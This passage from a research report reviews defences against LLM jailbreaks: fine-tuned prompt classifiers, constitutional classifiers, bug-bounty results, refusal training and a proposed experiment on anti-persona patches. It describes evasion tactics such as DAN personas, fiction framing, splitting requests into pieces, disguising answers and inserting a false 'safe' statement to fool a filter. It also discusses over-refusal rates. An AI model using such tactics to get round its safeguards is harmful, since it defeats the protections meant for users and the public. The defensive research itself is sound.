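The defence started with one or more successful examples of each strategy. Llama-3.1-70B summarized the strategy used in an example and wrote new prompts that applied it to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues then tested the defence on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions, such as ones that replaced a table or program with a paragraph, or a simple cipher with Morse code.

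The strongest of the five defences fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the model. Starting from one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three protected models, including GPT-4o.

Training on more generated variants greatly reduced the attack success rate. With one observed example per strategy and no variants, about 12% of attacks got past the fine-tuned classifier and succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number. This is good evidence that a filter can be narrow because it was trained on too few wordings.

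The type of defence also affects how broad it is, and a developer with a good collection of variants can still produce a narrow patch by matching text. In another defence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote text-matching patterns for the same observed and generated prompts. With only one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they held up much less well than the fine-tuned classifier against the altered versions.

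None of the six strategies is a DAN-style persona. The closest is probably the instruction to give a warning instead of refusing, which suspends the model's rules without assigning a character. Some generated prompts did use fiction, including a published example in which the model has to describe a character's methods for a film script.

The defence's training also included at least one example of every strategy in the tests, so the altered versions measure only how well it covers new forms of known strategies. This test suits the narrow-patch argument, which is about variants of a known strategy, but someone would have to repeat it with persona templates.

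The generated variants weren't always faithful to the originals. In one case, Llama turned a request for bomb-making instructions into a request for a household device that would warn people of an emergency. Training a filter to block prompts like this could make it refuse harmless requests. It could also make the filter look broader than it is, because one that blocks anything resembling a jailbreak will catch many variants without distinguishing harmful uses from harmless ones.

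These results concern a filter, and the model behind it stayed the same. The filter is also a language model and can follow instructions in the text it checks. Peng and colleagues found that one attack never got past the filter at first, but succeeded when they added a statement to each message saying that the message was safe.

### Training the model itself to refuse

There is less evidence that a model's own refusals generalize this well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that in preliminary experiments at Anthropic, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks didn't reliably generalize, for example from text to code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers. They give no figures, but their report supports the narrow-patch argument more directly than most published results, because they had trained against known attacks and checked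 what else the training covered.

*WildTeaming at Scale* describes an attempt to improve refusal training with better data. The researchers took about 17,000 jailbreak prompts from real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 identify the tactics in each. They found 105,000 uses of tactics and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. They then had language models combine these tactics into new jailbreaks and built a training set of 262,000 prompts and responses.

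Earlier public safety datasets contained much simpler attacks. The researchers found an average of 1.8 tactics per prompt in a sample from HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, compared with 6.6 in a collection of DAN-type templates. A model trained only on data like HH-RLHF would have encountered few prompts that combine a character with several other techniques.

The new dataset contains harmful and harmless requests, with both kinds written plainly and in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers report that training on plain requests made models safer against jailbreaks, and that training on jailbreaks helped with plain requests. Training on both worked best, and adding more data gradually improved the results. Refusal training can therefore generalize beyond the particular wordings in its examples. But this dataset was very large and varied, and a quick patch against DAN would probably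 use much less data.

### Classifiers that also check the answer

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check the model's answers as it writes them. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.

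Their main automated test used questions about chemical weapons and included 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with techniques and text changes they had not used to vary the training examples. They discarded any attempt that failed on a model without safety training, so that ineffective jailbreaks wouldn't inflate the defence's results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of the held-out attempts without the classifiers, and the system blocked more than 95% with them. If the classifiers never caused the model to answer an attempt it would have refused, they stopped at least 94% of the attempts it would otherwise have answered (this report's calculation).

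This is much higher coverage than a narrow patch would have. The classifiers generally improved with more kinds of variation in training, more data and a larger model. For the classifier that checks prompts, a larger model also narrowed the gap between familiar and held-out attacks. A developer could therefore increase coverage without collecting more wordings.

The result isn't direct evidence about personas, because the test combined many techniques and the averages don't show how persona templates performed. The answer classifier may not need to recognize a persona. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are much the same whether the model gives them as DAN or as itself, so a classifier that recognizes the instructions can block them whatever prompt produced them. The defence therefore works across many kinds of prompt but covers only a narrow range of subjects, and it wouldn't stop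 a DAN prompt that asks for help with burglary.

In a separate comparison, Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of the system. The results suggest how much each part contributes.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety-trained model | about 14% |
| With the prompt classifier | 2% |
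| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training alone made little difference to these attacks, even though the same company built the model and the classifiers. The success rate was low even without safety training, probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Still, the comparison shows that a commercial system can be broadly protected on one subject even when the refusals of the model inside it are easy to get around.

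### When attackers adapt

Testing a defence on a fixed set of held-out variants doesn't measure how well it performs against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers have publicly broken several promising defences within hours of release, and that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may be able to exploit it. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that with full access to a paraphrasing model used as a defence, they could construct an input that made it reproduce a chosen attack string exactly.

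Sharma and colleagues offered rewards of up to $15,000 to anyone who could break a prototype of their classifiers. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one method that would get the protected model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried DAN templates and role play, among many other techniques, but no submission got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful submissions mainly disguised the questions as harmless or drew out very long answers, which scored well because they included so much information.

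In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later version with the same design but a much lower refusal rate, and it did worse. Attackers found four methods that got it to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours per method. The questions and participants had also changed, so the prototype's stricter setting may not fully explain the difference.

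Many attacks on this system split a harmful request into pieces for the model to put together, or got the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and later with a two-stage version that uses less compute. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

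| System | Queries by attackers | Serious jailbreaks | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The newer systems appear about twice as resistant, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the second would still occur about a quarter of the time (this report's calculation). Experts outside the reward programme also found general methods of breaking the two-stage version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A final version also uses the model's internal activations. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody found a method that made it answer all eight questions as fully as an unprotected model would.

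These rates can't be compared with GPTFuzzer's success rate per query, because GPTFuzzer counts one harmful answer as a success, while a serious jailbreak here has to work on most of the questions. For the argument that patches are narrow, the attackers' methods matter more than their success rate. Splitting a request into pieces isn't a variant of DAN, so its success shows that a defence is incomplete, but not that it covers personas badly.

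### The cost to harmless users

Jain and colleagues note that a model trained only on harmful prompts soon refuses everything. When they also trained it to avoid the harmful answers in their dataset, it began repeating single words and became unusable.

Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Their later classifiers for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of traffic. So a broad defence can block much less ordinary traffic as the method improves. The range of subjects also matters, since the improved classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when their rules covered more kinds of weapons.

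None of these rates is specific to harmless role play or fiction, which a patch against personas would be most likely to affect. An average over all traffic can hide that effect. If role play made up 1% of conversations and every additional refusal fell on it, an overall increase of 0.38 points would mean refusing 38% of role play. Even 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of it. These are this report's calculations, and the 1% share is invented. Classifiers for weapons information are unlikely to concentrate their refusals on role play in this way, but a classifier trained on thousands of DAN variants might.

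*WildTeaming at Scale* includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks in its training data, to reduce refusals of harmless requests. The equivalent for a persona patch would be to train on prompts that give a rule-breaking character a harmless question, and on ordinary stories with pirates, villains and job interviewers. A test of the patch should report refusals of each kind separately, because a developer might reasonably accept refusals of harmless questions inside a DAN template, but refusals to play a villain in a story would be much harder to justify.

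Paraphrasing has a different drawback, because it changes every prompt, including harmless ones. Jain and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco.

### An experiment that would measure a patch's breadth

The most informative experiment would start with an open model that still answers harmful questions inside persona templates. Researchers would fine-tune copies of it to refuse a chosen set of these templates. They would then know exactly what the patch contained, whereas outsiders studying ChatGPT have to infer this from its behaviour.

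The copies should differ in how many variants they train on, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with variants repeated to keep the training set the same size, as in Peng and colleagues' study. At least one type of persona should be left out of training. For example, the researchers could train on villains in stories and test on imaginary AI systems without rules. If coverage of the missing type rises with the number of training variants, more wordings can teach a model to resist the persona strategy. If it doesn't rise, the patch covers only the types of persona used in training.

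The test would use templates that worked before the patch and variants that differ from them by increasing amounts. The closest variants would contain only typos or synonyms. Others would paraphrase the whole template, rename the character, or replace both the character and the story. The researchers should choose all the variants before seeing results from the patched model, have people label each variant's strategy blind, and count only the variants that work on the unpatched model.

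The controls would include padded templates, as well as format demands, encoded requests and plain harmful questions with no persona. With these controls, the explanations would predict different results.

| What the patch covers | Reworded templates | New character and story | Jailbreaks without a persona | Plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Still work | Still work | Still work | No change |
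| Wording | Mostly fail | Still work | Still work | No change |
| Persona strategy | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Still work | No change |
| Harmful requests in general | Fail more often | Fail more often | Fail more often | More refusals |

Researchers should give each variant the same number of attempts and report single-attempt results separately. If none of 300 independent variants works, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1% (this report's calculation). Variants of the same template aren't fully independent, so the test would need many different seeds. The researchers could then run GPTFuzzer on the original and patched models with the same query budget to see how much harder the patch makes it to search for a working jailbreak.

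Evaluators should check the judge against human labels on replies to the variants themselves. A refusal classifier would be badly misleading because a character can evade a question without refusing it, as the evolved personas in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* did.

Existing studies supply most of these parts separately.

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing work | What is missing |
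|---|---|---|
| One model before and after a patch | Shen and colleagues' tests of three GPT-3.5 versions | Knowledge of what OpenAI changed |
| Different numbers of training variants | Peng and colleagues | Persona templates, and a type left out of training |
| Held-out attempts that work without the defence | Sharma and colleagues | Separate results for personas |
| Labels for strategies | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Human labels for mutated templates |
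| Jailbreaks without a persona | Wei and colleagues' format demands | The same tests before and after a patch |
| A judge checked against people | Mu's comparison of six judges | Replies to mutated persona templates |
| Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | *WildTeaming at Scale* | A refusal rate for ordinary role play |

Researchers could run the experiment without a frontier model or a developer's cooperation, since Peng and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter classifier and published their code. But a patch made on a small open model may be narrower or broader than a commercial developer's. To measure how broad a commercial patch was, the developer would have to test the same variants on the model from before and after the patch.
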